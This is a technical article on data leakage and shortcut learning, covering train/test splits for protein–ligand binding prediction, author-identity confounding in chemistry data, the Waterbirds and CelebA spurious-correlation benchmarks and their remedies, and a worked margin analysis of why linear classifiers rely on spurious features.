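CleanSplit keeps the standard test set and removes training complexes that resemble it. Li and colleagues instead redistributed all of PDBbind into new training, validation and test sets, called LP-PDBBind ("leak-proof"). No training protein should have a sequence similarity above 0.5 to any protein in the other two sets. The limit for molecules is 0.99, which separates only practically identical ones, because the researchers wanted models to learn how similar molecules interact with different proteins. LP-PDBBind therefore mainly tests models on new proteins, and a model can still benefit from having seen similar molecules.

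Buhmann and colleagues found that 74% of LP-PDBBind's test structures share a protein with the training set, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on proteins. They matched proteins by database identifier, and one identifier can cover parts of a long protein with dissimilar sequences. They also list somewhat different set sizes, so they may have examined another version. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, it is safer to treat LP-PDBBind as a stricter test than CASF-2016, but not as free of overlap.

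Li and colleagues retrained four scoring methods on their new training set. AutoDock Vina is a physics-inspired formula with six adjustable parameters. RF-Score counts pairs of nearby atoms, InteractionGraphNet analyses the structure as a network of atoms, and DeepDTA reads only the protein's sequence and a text description of the molecule. The researchers also assembled BDB2020+, a set of 115 newer complexes that they had filtered for similarity in the same way. The table gives typical errors in kilocalories per mole, where about 1.4 correspond to one unit of pK:

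| Method | Error on LP-PDBBind test, original | Error after retraining | Correlation on BDB2020+, original | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| InteractionGraphNet | 1.82 | 2.16 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The original versions of the three machine-learning models were trained on some of the test complexes, which made their errors look smaller. The effect was largest for DeepDTA, whose error of 1.34 was the lowest of the four and close to the 1.41 that the retrained version reached on its own training data. On the newer complexes, the original DeepDTA had the lowest correlation of all.

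All four methods did better on BDB2020+ after retraining, which Li and colleagues attribute to a more diverse and representative training set. But they had also removed faulty structures and unusual molecules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing overlap. AutoDock Vina improved the most, with its error on the newer complexes falling from 3.31 to 2.10. It has only six parameters and could hardly have memorised its training data, so its improvement, at least, must have another explanation, such as parameters that suit these data better.

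The researchers also tested the methods on 23 complexes of EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers. RF-Score's correlation rose from −0.15 to 0.52 and InteractionGraphNet's from 0.36 to 0.65. With so few complexes, chance could account for part of these changes. On 40 complexes of the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, InteractionGraphNet's correlation fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61, while the other three methods improved.

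Keeping similar complexes apart is difficult because a molecule may link two otherwise unrelated proteins and a protein may link thousands of molecules. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Their software groups similar items, then searches for a good approximate solution.

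### Withholding whole groups of proteins

In December 2025, Kopko and colleagues published a stricter test for little-studied proteins. They chose seven proteins from CASF-2016 and, for each one, removed from the training data every complex with a similar pocket. The removed complexes became the test sets, which ranged from 207 to 2,714 structures. The seven proteins are actually well studied, so the researchers could simulate an unfamiliar target while already knowing the answers.

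GEMS's predictions had a correlation of 0.815 with the measured values on CASF-2016, but the average over the seven groups was 0.470 and the lowest was 0.236. GenScore's correlation in one group was 0.047, hardly better than guessing, although it did better than the other models in two other groups. In four of the seven groups, no model reached 0.5. David Graber, one of the developers of GEMS, worked on both this study and the CleanSplit study. The CleanSplit study had concluded that GEMS understands what makes molecules bind tightly and does not rely on memorisation, but the new result makes that conclusion look too strong.

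Smaller training sets don't fully explain the fall, because models trained on them still did well on CASF-2016. Part of it may come from the difference between the tests. CASF-2016 mixes many proteins, so a model can raise its score by learning which of them tend to bind tightly. Within a group of similar pockets, that helps much less, and the model has to rank the molecules. In the earlier example, the rule that used only each protein's average would fall from 0.71 to zero if tested on a single protein. The group results are still more relevant to chemists, who usually compare many molecules for one target.

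A laboratory that works on a new protein may have a few measurements of its own. To imitate this, the researchers set aside 25 complexes from each group. In one experiment, they used the 25 only to decide when to stop training. In the other, they trained the finished model a little further on them. The table shows the average correlations:

| Model | CASF-2016 | Seven groups, no target data | 25 complexes to decide when to stop | 25 complexes for further training |
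|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | 0.815 | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.537 |
| GEMS with ATOMICA | 0.808 | 0.498 | 0.519 | 0.550 |

The 25 complexes improved the predictions on average but worsened them in some groups. In one group, accuracy on the unfamiliar pockets peaked early in training and then declined. The usual validation data come from the familiar proteins, so a developer relying on these data would have missed the peak.

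### Whether pretraining helps

ATOMICA, in the second row of the table, is a model that other researchers trained on more than two million structures of interacting molecules. It learned to restore hidden parts of these structures and correct shifted atoms, which requires no binding measurements. Adding its embeddings to GEMS, as Kopko and colleagues did, brought no benefit on the standard test, CASF-2016, but improved the results in six of the seven groups, so testing only on CASF-2016 would have missed the gain.

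The average gain was only 0.028, and ATOMICA's pretraining data overlap with PDBbind. The researchers do not regard this as leakage, because the pretraining data included no binding strengths. But they may have included some of the withheld proteins, an advantage ATOMICA would not have with a truly new protein. Its embeddings are ordered by molecular weight as well as by binding strength, so they may have helped GEMS partly by making the molecule's size easier to use.

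In *HonestAffinity*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result with ESM-2, a model pretrained on protein sequences. They trained the same small network once with ESM-2's embeddings and once with a simple code for each amino acid, which the network learned from the binding data. With ESM-2, the correlation was 0.034 higher on CASF-2016 but 0.024 to 0.064 lower on three versions of the LP-PDBBind test set. The researchers suggest that ESM-2 mainly helps a model distinguish proteins within families in its training data, and can mislead it about other families.

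Their data do not fully support this explanation. They describe the three versions of the test set as successively stricter limits on similarity, whereas Li and colleagues defined them as levels of data quality. ESM-2 raised the correlation by 0.019 on LP-PDBBind's validation set, which should be just as dissimilar to the training data as the test set. The correlation fell consistently on the test set, but something other than unfamiliar proteins may have caused this.

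Pretraining on physics gave clearer benefits. Buhmann and colleagues tested models on the eight well-studied proteins after removing all other structures with a similar protein or molecule from the training data. They then added between 0% and 80% of each protein's measurements to the training data. Before training on PDBbind, one network had learned to predict the energies of about 500,000 small molecules, as calculated with quantum mechanics, and another had learned to generate realistic small molecules.

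Both pretraining tasks improved on the same network without pretraining, and the energy calculations helped most. The advantage was largest when the models had few or no measurements for the target, and shrank as they got more. Including hydrogen atoms, which earlier models of this kind had left out, also helped most when measurements were scarce. The pretraining tasks included neither proteins nor binding strengths, so the network could not learn from them which proteins tend to bind tightly. However, the test molecules were less varied than those in real drug projects, and PDBbind contains almost no molecules that fail to bind.

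The networks trained on many proteins beat models trained only on the target's own data when there were about 11 measurements per target. With about 185 measurements per target, most of the models did equally well. More elaborate networks performed very poorly, perhaps because they overfitted to the biased data.

Predicted structures can provide additional training examples where no crystal structure exists, though the binding strengths still have to come from experiments. The company SandboxAQ reports in *On Improving Experimental Binding Affinity Predictions with Synthetic Data* that training on predicted structures improved performance when it kept only the high-confidence ones, but not when it used all of them.

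### Recognising the chemist

PDBbind collects published results, as does ChEMBL, a much larger database of measurements of how molecules affect proteins. The chemists who publish these results also decide which molecules to make. A laboratory may study the same few proteins for years and build its molecules from favourite parts. Its molecules would then resemble one another, and many would be active against those proteins. The laboratory would be a confounder, like the hospital in the X-ray studies.

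In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested whether a molecule's structure reveals who made it. They selected 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each. They gave a classifier each molecule's fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. To prevent simple copying, they kept all molecules with the same central skeleton together in either the training or the test data.

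The classifier's first choice was listed as an author on the paper that reported the molecule for 27% of the test molecules, and at least one of its first five choices was for 60%. A baseline that used only how often each author occurred reached 0.03% and 0.15%. Authors are an imperfect stand-in for chemists, because many papers also list biologists and other colleagues who did not design the molecules.

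The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. It received the name of the protein and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model, but not the fingerprint. They compared it with models that used other inputs:

| Input, in addition to the protein's name | AUC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
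| Fingerprint | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 |

The author probabilities were almost as useful as the fingerprint. The fingerprint had a larger lead on average precision, another measure of accuracy (0.430 to 0.399), but both gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict activity largely by inferring what a chemist was trying to achieve.

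This experiment does not prove that the fingerprint model relies on authors, because the author probabilities are calculated from the structure. Blevins and Quigley found that simple models could reconstruct many entries of a fingerprint from these probabilities, with a typical AUC of about 0.9. The second model may therefore have used ordinary chemistry preserved in the 1,815 probabilities. They see this as a sign of how closely chemistry and authorship are linked in the data, but it also means their test can't separate the two.

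The researchers recommend training on some authors and testing on others, which would better show whether a model relies on the habits of particular laboratories. If its accuracy fell much further than it does with new molecular skeletons, that would suggest that it relies on them. With 1,815 authors, ChEMBL seems to have plenty of independent sources. For a single protein, however, only a few laboratories may have supplied most of the active molecules, and the data may then be closer to the two-hospital example.

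The same check would be useful for Boltz-2, a recent model that predicts both the structure of a complex and its approximate binding strength. Blevins and Quigley mention it among the structure models whose developers sometimes claim better binding predictions. They argue that chemists' styles may inflate such results, but they did not test Boltz-2. A convincing test of such a model would use proteins, molecules and laboratories that are all absent from the training data, and would report how well the model ranks molecules on each protein separately.

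## Waterbirds and hair colour: experiments with a planted correlation

Hospital scans and drug measurements contain many spurious features, and researchers often discover them only after a model has failed. In controlled experiments, they know the spurious feature from the start and can change its correlation with the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background is as good a shortcut as the blue tint in the melanoma example.

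The same paper uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Nobody planted this correlation, but researchers can study it in the same way because CelebA records every person's gender.

Two labels and two values of the spurious feature make four groups. In Waterbirds, the training images divide as follows:

| | On water | On land |
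|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Of CelebA's 162,770 training images, 44% show non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and only 1% blond men. The worst-group error is the highest error rate among these four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with standard methods. On Waterbirds, it classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

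Gender is a much weaker shortcut for hair colour than the background is for bird type. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. The best rule that uses only gender is right 85% of the time, and it answers "not blond" for everyone, because most of the women are not blond either. To do better, a network has to use the hair as well. Gender can still affect its answer when the hair colour is hard to judge, since about 98% of the men are not blond.

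### Larger models did worse on the exceptions

*Reweighting* is a simple way to protect rare groups. It multiplies the error on each training example by 1/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of training examples in that example's group, so all four groups have the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained reweighted models of many sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from a network already trained on other images, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of them, and trained a linear classifier on those combinations.

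On CelebA, the smallest model had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while large models that fit the training data exactly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 random combinations, and the best model that fit all the training data had an error of 42.4%. Average test error, however, fell as models grew on both datasets.

The large models failed most often on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they had classified these groups perfectly in training. They had memorised the training examples without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

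Small models did well only with reweighting. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. Reweighting works only while a model still makes errors in training, because multiplying the errors by different weights changes little once they are close to zero in every group.

### Why the background leaves less to memorise

An overparameterised model can follow any rule and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. In Waterbirds, classifying by background leaves 56 + 184 = 240 exceptions, while classifying by the bird with 90% accuracy would leave about 480. The background rule therefore requires less memorisation, even though it will misclassify new birds on the wrong background.

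The researchers tested this idea on simulated data with 3,000 examples and 200 dimensions. The label is either +1 or −1. Half of the dimensions contain the label plus noise with a variance of 100. The other half contain a spurious attribute, also +1 or −1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The attribute equals the label in 90% of the examples.

Averaging the 100 core dimensions gives the right label about 84% of the time, so a model that relies on them must memorise about 476 of the 3,000 examples. A model can recover the spurious attribute almost without error, so if it relies on that attribute instead, it must memorise only the 300 minority examples. The simulation matched the results on images. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. With the spurious dimensions replaced by pure noise, a large model did best.

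Two quantities control the effect:

- The *majority fraction* is the proportion of training examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label. At 50%, following the attribute would leave 1,500 exceptions, and large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones.
- The *spurious-core information ratio* is the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise, here 100. Small models had the advantage only when this ratio was sufficiently high, and never when it was below 1.

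Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a linear model. Its worst-group error is at least two thirds when the data has enough extra noise dimensions, which the model can use for memorising, but can be below one quarter without them. The proof assumes that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds or CelebA.

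The explanation fits the simulation better than it fits CelebA, where gender alone would leave at least 15% of the faces to memorise. The researchers acknowledge that a core feature might be accurate but too complex for training to favour. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) add in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that networks learn shortcut features faster, and that these features can still dominate when a penalty controls the margin (the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary).

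### Remedies that use group labels

Developers can reduce the influence of a large majority by *subsampling*, which means discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Following the background would now misclassify 112 of them, compared with about 22 for the rule that uses the bird and is right 90% of the time.

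On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a subsample of only 3.4% of the training images. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than that of the best small model trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. But subsampling discards expensive labels, and the size of the smallest group limits how many examples remain.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, keeps all the data. It minimises the loss, a measure of error that takes the model's confidence into account, in whichever group currently has the highest loss. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, each group starts with the same weight. After each training example, the algorithm increases the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion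 to the group's weight. These weights also respond to how difficult each group is for the model, whereas in reweighting they depend only on group size.

Like reweighting, group DRO has little effect once a model fits every training example. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. To prevent an exact fit, the researchers penalised large parameters at least 1,000 times as strongly as usual. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% and 21.3%, so the penalty was not enough by itself. Stopping after a single pass through the training data had a similar effect to the penalty.

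Group DRO also tolerates some errors in the choice of groups. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Training with the resulting 64 groups still gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a remedy that takes less computation. They first train a network on all the data as usual, then remove its last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. They run a small set of images with equally many examples from each group through the remaining layers and train a new last layer on the resulting features, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features. To use more of the available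 data, they repeat this training with ten random balanced sets and average the results.

The paper compares these remedies by worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error:

| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
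| Subsampling | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

A *validation set* is a set of labelled examples that developers normally use to choose a model's settings. Average accuracy falls with every remedy for which the table lists it. This is partly because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

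Waterbirds makes last-layer retraining look easier than it would usually be. Its creators placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set, which therefore contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the much larger training set. They point out that developers would normally split off the validation set at random. A random split would have the same imbalance as the training data and contain only about 14 waterbirds on land.

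### Core features that a network learns but underuses

Retraining one layer can help only if the earlier layers already recognise the birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on the matching background. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
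|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. It had learned features of the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The memorisation argument therefore can't fully explain why these networks rely on the background. If the bird alone gives the right answer about 94% of the time, classifying by the bird would leave hardly more exceptions to memorise than classifying by the background.

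These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned their bird features there. The researchers therefore repeated the test with networks that had not been pretrained. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and one of a harder pair, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half was the core feature. When the top half always predicted the bottom half in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data still recovered high accuracy when the harder pair was handwritten digits or clothing, but not when it was cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, retraining worked for all three pairs.

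Retraining only the last layer may not be enough, because a network can discard useful information in earlier layers. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms the features before retraining so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This raised the unweighted average of the group accuracies on Waterbirds but slightly lowered it for some methods on CelebA.

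### Remedies without group labels

Group labels can be expensive too, and developers can assign them only if they already suspect a spurious feature. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts remedies by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all.

*Just Train Twice* trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples the first misclassified, many of which contradict the shortcut. Developers have usually chosen its settings using group labels in the validation set, although the method is often presented as not needing them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested it without those labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA, where ordinary training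 reached 57.6% in the same comparison.

Their own method, MARLA, sets aside a fifth of the training data and gives more weight to examples for which an ordinary model assigns a low probability to the true label. It finds the few directions in the model's features along which these examples vary most, then learns a correction to the model's output using only those directions. The researchers chose its settings based on accuracy on the worst-performing label, which requires no group labels. MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA, close to the methods that use group labels.

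Both methods assume that difficult examples are exceptions to a shortcut, but an example can also be difficult because its label is wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that even Waterbirds contains mislabelled birds. Gourabathina and colleagues list incorrect labels as a limitation of MARLA, and add that MARLA cannot recover a core feature the original model did not learn.

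A simpler approach is to change the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks less dependent on shortcuts. They tested this on Geirhos and colleagues' moon-and-star task, other artificial datasets, and Waterbirds and CelebA. Higher learning rates make confident mistakes more likely on examples that contradict the shortcut, and the effect seems to depend on these mistakes.

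If developers know what the spurious feature is but have not labelled it, a few labels may be enough. In Waterbirds and two medical collections, CheXpert and ISIC 2020, *SpurCon* (2026) used ten hand-labelled images from each group to estimate the spurious feature in all the other images. The method still did better than its baseline when 20% of the hand-assigned labels were wrong.

### Large pretrained models

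Among models trained on huge collections of images and text, larger models have not reliably relied less on shortcuts, even though the training data contain far more backgrounds than Waterbirds does. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 such models from 16 families. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with overall performance but only 0.05 with bias on images with several spurious features. In comparisons where only size differed, the larger models were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on UrbanCars, an artificial dataset with several spurious features.

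Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020, though the loss here is much smaller. The cause may also differ, since the memorisation argument applies to models that fit their training examples exactly.

Changes other than size can help. In the whitening study, the newer language model DeBERTa had a much higher worst-group accuracy than the older BERT on a task in which words such as "never" are a spurious feature. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) took image representations from large pretrained models and made them insensitive to the background. The resulting worst-group accuracy was nearly the same whether 95% or 100% of the training birds appeared on the matching background. Reweighting could not achieve this at 100%, because there would be no birds on the other background to give more weight to.

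### From planted correlations to natural ones

Some of the earlier medical cases have the same structure as Waterbirds. The pneumonia X-rays divide into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, and the 1,353 NIH images with pneumonia correspond to the waterbirds on land. Group DRO or last-layer retraining could use those images. In the first COVID-19 dataset, two of the four groups were empty, so developers would have needed new images to use either method.

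Networks also learn core features alongside natural shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on nine broad object categories. It correctly classified 92% of objects against a black background but only 86% against randomly swapped backgrounds. Retraining the last layer on images with swapped backgrounds improved both results but slightly lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

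Last-layer retraining was less effective at stopping such networks from classifying objects by texture. When an image's shape and texture matched different objects, the original network classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

The remedies can even do harm on natural data. Gourabathina and colleagues compared them on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease in which some age and sex groups are rare. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels to choose each method's settings. Automatic Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer with more weight on difficult examples:

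| Method | Waterbirds | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| MARLA | 90.7% | 95.0% |

Ordinary training already worked well for every group on GRACE, so the remedies had little to correct. Two of the three remedies that had helped on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy on GRACE.

On CheXpert, the collection of chest X-rays, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% without group labels. But retraining the classifier with equal weight on each diagnosis, which also needs no group labels, reached 74.6%. On Waterbirds, the same simple method reached only 76.3%, compared with MARLA's 90.1%. Much of the problem on CheXpert may therefore come from the rarity of some diagnoses, so an improvement there is weak evidence that a method removes shortcuts.

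Natural data may also contain groups that nobody has thought of. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that leaving a group out of group DRO can raise the error in that group, but does not always do so. On CheXpert, group DRO still helped when it used only patients' race, raising worst-group accuracy over combinations of race and gender to 69.6%, from 41.7% with ordinary training.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises Waterbirds and CelebA because they test narrow tasks with groups that researchers know in advance. It used a much wider range of spurious correlations to test large models that answer questions about images, and the best model scored 37.9%.

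## A linear classifier worked through: why training leans on a feature it does not need

Kirichenko and colleagues' networks could recognise birds without a background, yet they relied on the background whenever there was one. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study this kind of reliance in tasks simple enough to solve with algebra. The core feature in these tasks always gives the right label, and a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, can use it. They ask why training still makes the classifier use a spurious feature that is right only some of the time.

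In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and is simple to learn. Two common explanations for why a classifier relies on the spurious feature therefore don't apply. One is that the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds useful information. The other is that the spurious feature is simpler to learn.

Training uses the spurious feature even when the classifier does not need it. In one experiment, a linear classifier had to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The researchers turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough to separate the training images perfectly. They then added a spurious feature with two possible values, like a background colour. It usually agreed with the label in training but never in the test. The more often it had agreed in training, the lower the test accuracy.

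The tasks also exclude several other causes of failure. The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing, and it is independent of the spurious feature among examples with the same label. The two features occupy separate parts of the input, and the spurious feature takes only two values in training.

### Four points and the widest margin

In the melanoma example, let the label y be +1 for a melanoma and −1 for a harmless mole. Let x measure the border of the lesion, positive for irregular and negative for regular, and let s be +1 for a blue tint and −1 otherwise. A linear classifier computes the score

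w · x + v · s

and answers "melanoma" if the score is positive. The margin of a photograph is its score multiplied by y, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

The *max-margin classifier* has the smallest weights, measured by w² + v², that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the two answers. Under common conditions, ordinary training of a linear classifier on separable data approaches this classifier if it continues long enough.

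In the simplest version of the task, x always equals y. The tint s equals y in a proportion p of the photographs and −y in the rest. The data contain only four different points, two for the majority and two for the exceptions. A majority photograph has the margin w + v and an exception has w − v. Both margins must be at least 1, so w must be at least 1 + |v|. Any weight on the tint therefore requires more weight on the border, and the smallest weights that meet both constraints are w = 1 and v = 0.

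The proportion p does not appear in this calculation. Even if the tint agrees with the label in 99% of photographs, the max-margin classifier gives it zero weight, as long as the data contain the exceptions. The four-point dataset has the same groups as Waterbirds, but it does not reproduce the failure.

### The geometric cause: fewer exceptions are easier to fit

Some real melanomas have almost regular borders, so their x is close to zero, and only a large w can give them a margin of 1. A larger collection is likely to contain more extreme cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit both the digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects, grew with the number of training images. They suspect, but did not prove, that this is because larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

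The exceptions are a small part of the data, so fitting them alone takes smaller weights than fitting everything. This gap is called a *geometric skew*. Because of it, the classifier can use the tint for the majority and the border mainly for the exceptions.

Suppose the hardest majority photograph has a border value of 0.1 in the correct direction, and the hardest exception has 0.5. Using only the border requires w = 10. If the classifier also uses the tint, it has to satisfy

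0.1w + v ≥ 1 and 0.5w − v ≥ 1.

Adding the two gives 0.6w ≥ 2, so w is at least 3.33. The smallest solution is w = 3.33 and v = 0.67, with a total size √(w² + v²) of 3.4 instead of 10. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the tint, although the border alone classifies every photograph correctly. If the tint is misleading, this classifier is wrong whenever the border value is below 0.2.

For all tasks of this kind, Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the spurious weight. Let r be the size of the core weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit all the data. When the spurious feature is +1 or −1, a simplified form of their theorem is

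1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

Their proof also yields a sharper lower bound, 1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4N²)), where N is the size of the core weights needed for all the data. The table keeps the hardest majority photograph at 0.1, so N = 10, and varies the hardest exception:

| Hardest exception | r | Simplified lower bound | Sharper lower bound | Exact v | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 9 |
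| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | none | none | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | none | none | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the tint lowers a majority photograph's margin by 2v, so a photograph with a margin of exactly 1 is misclassified once v exceeds 0.5. The sharper lower bound guarantees that v exceeds 0.5 in the first two rows. In the fourth row, the upper bound guarantees that the photograph's margin is still at least 0.5 after the reversal.

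Collecting more photographs in the same proportions adds hard cases to both groups. If the weights needed grow as some power of the number of examples, r depends only on the proportion of exceptions. With square-root growth and 5% exceptions, r would be √0.05, or about 0.22, however large the collection. Adding only exceptions would raise r and reduce the reliance on the tint. But the theorem bounds a weight, not an error rate. In the one-feature example, harder photographs would also increase w, so the tint would change the answer for fewer photographs.

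Copying the exceptions or giving them more weight does not change r, because it adds no new points. This is consistent with the Waterbirds results, where reweighting did little once a model fit every training example, but subsampling to equal groups helped. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest another remedy, multiplying the exceptions' margins by a small constant during training to make those examples harder to fit. In the example with 0.1 and 0.5, a constant of 0.2 gives w = 10 and v = 0. A constant of 0.1 would overcorrect and give v = −0.83, so the classifier would treat blue as a sign of a harmless mole. Developers would have to choose the constant carefully and know which examples are the exceptions.

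The same geometry can cause failure even when the visible feature is unrelated to the label. The researchers tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, making about 20 of them greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. When all the test images were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. Each tinted image contains a bright copy of the picture in one colour channel and a faint copy in the other. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a normal picture for bluish images but a negative for greenish ones. Greenish images will therefore mislead a classifier that has learned from this difference. An audit such as G-AUDIT would give the tint a utility of zero, because the tint alone does not predict the animal. The accuracy drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

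### The statistical cause: what the first steps leave behind

Training approaches the max-margin classifier only after a very long run. Developers stop much earlier, and at that point a classifier can rely on the tint even in the four-point dataset, which has no geometric skew.

Gradient descent usually starts with small weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse weights that start at zero and the exponential loss, which is e^(−margin) averaged over the examples. For the four points it equals

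p · e^(−(w + v)) + (1 − p) · e^(−(w − v)).

With very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

- w: p · e^(−(w + v)) + (1 − p) · e^(−(w − v))
- v: p · e^(−(w + v)) − (1 − p) · e^(−(w − v))

At the start, both exponentials are 1, so the border weight grows at a rate of 1 and the tint weight at a rate of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the tint agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs, its weight grows 80% as fast as the border's, even though the border always agrees with the label.

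These equations have an exact solution. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, then

w + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and w − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.9, this gives:

| t | Border weight w | Tint weight v | v / w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

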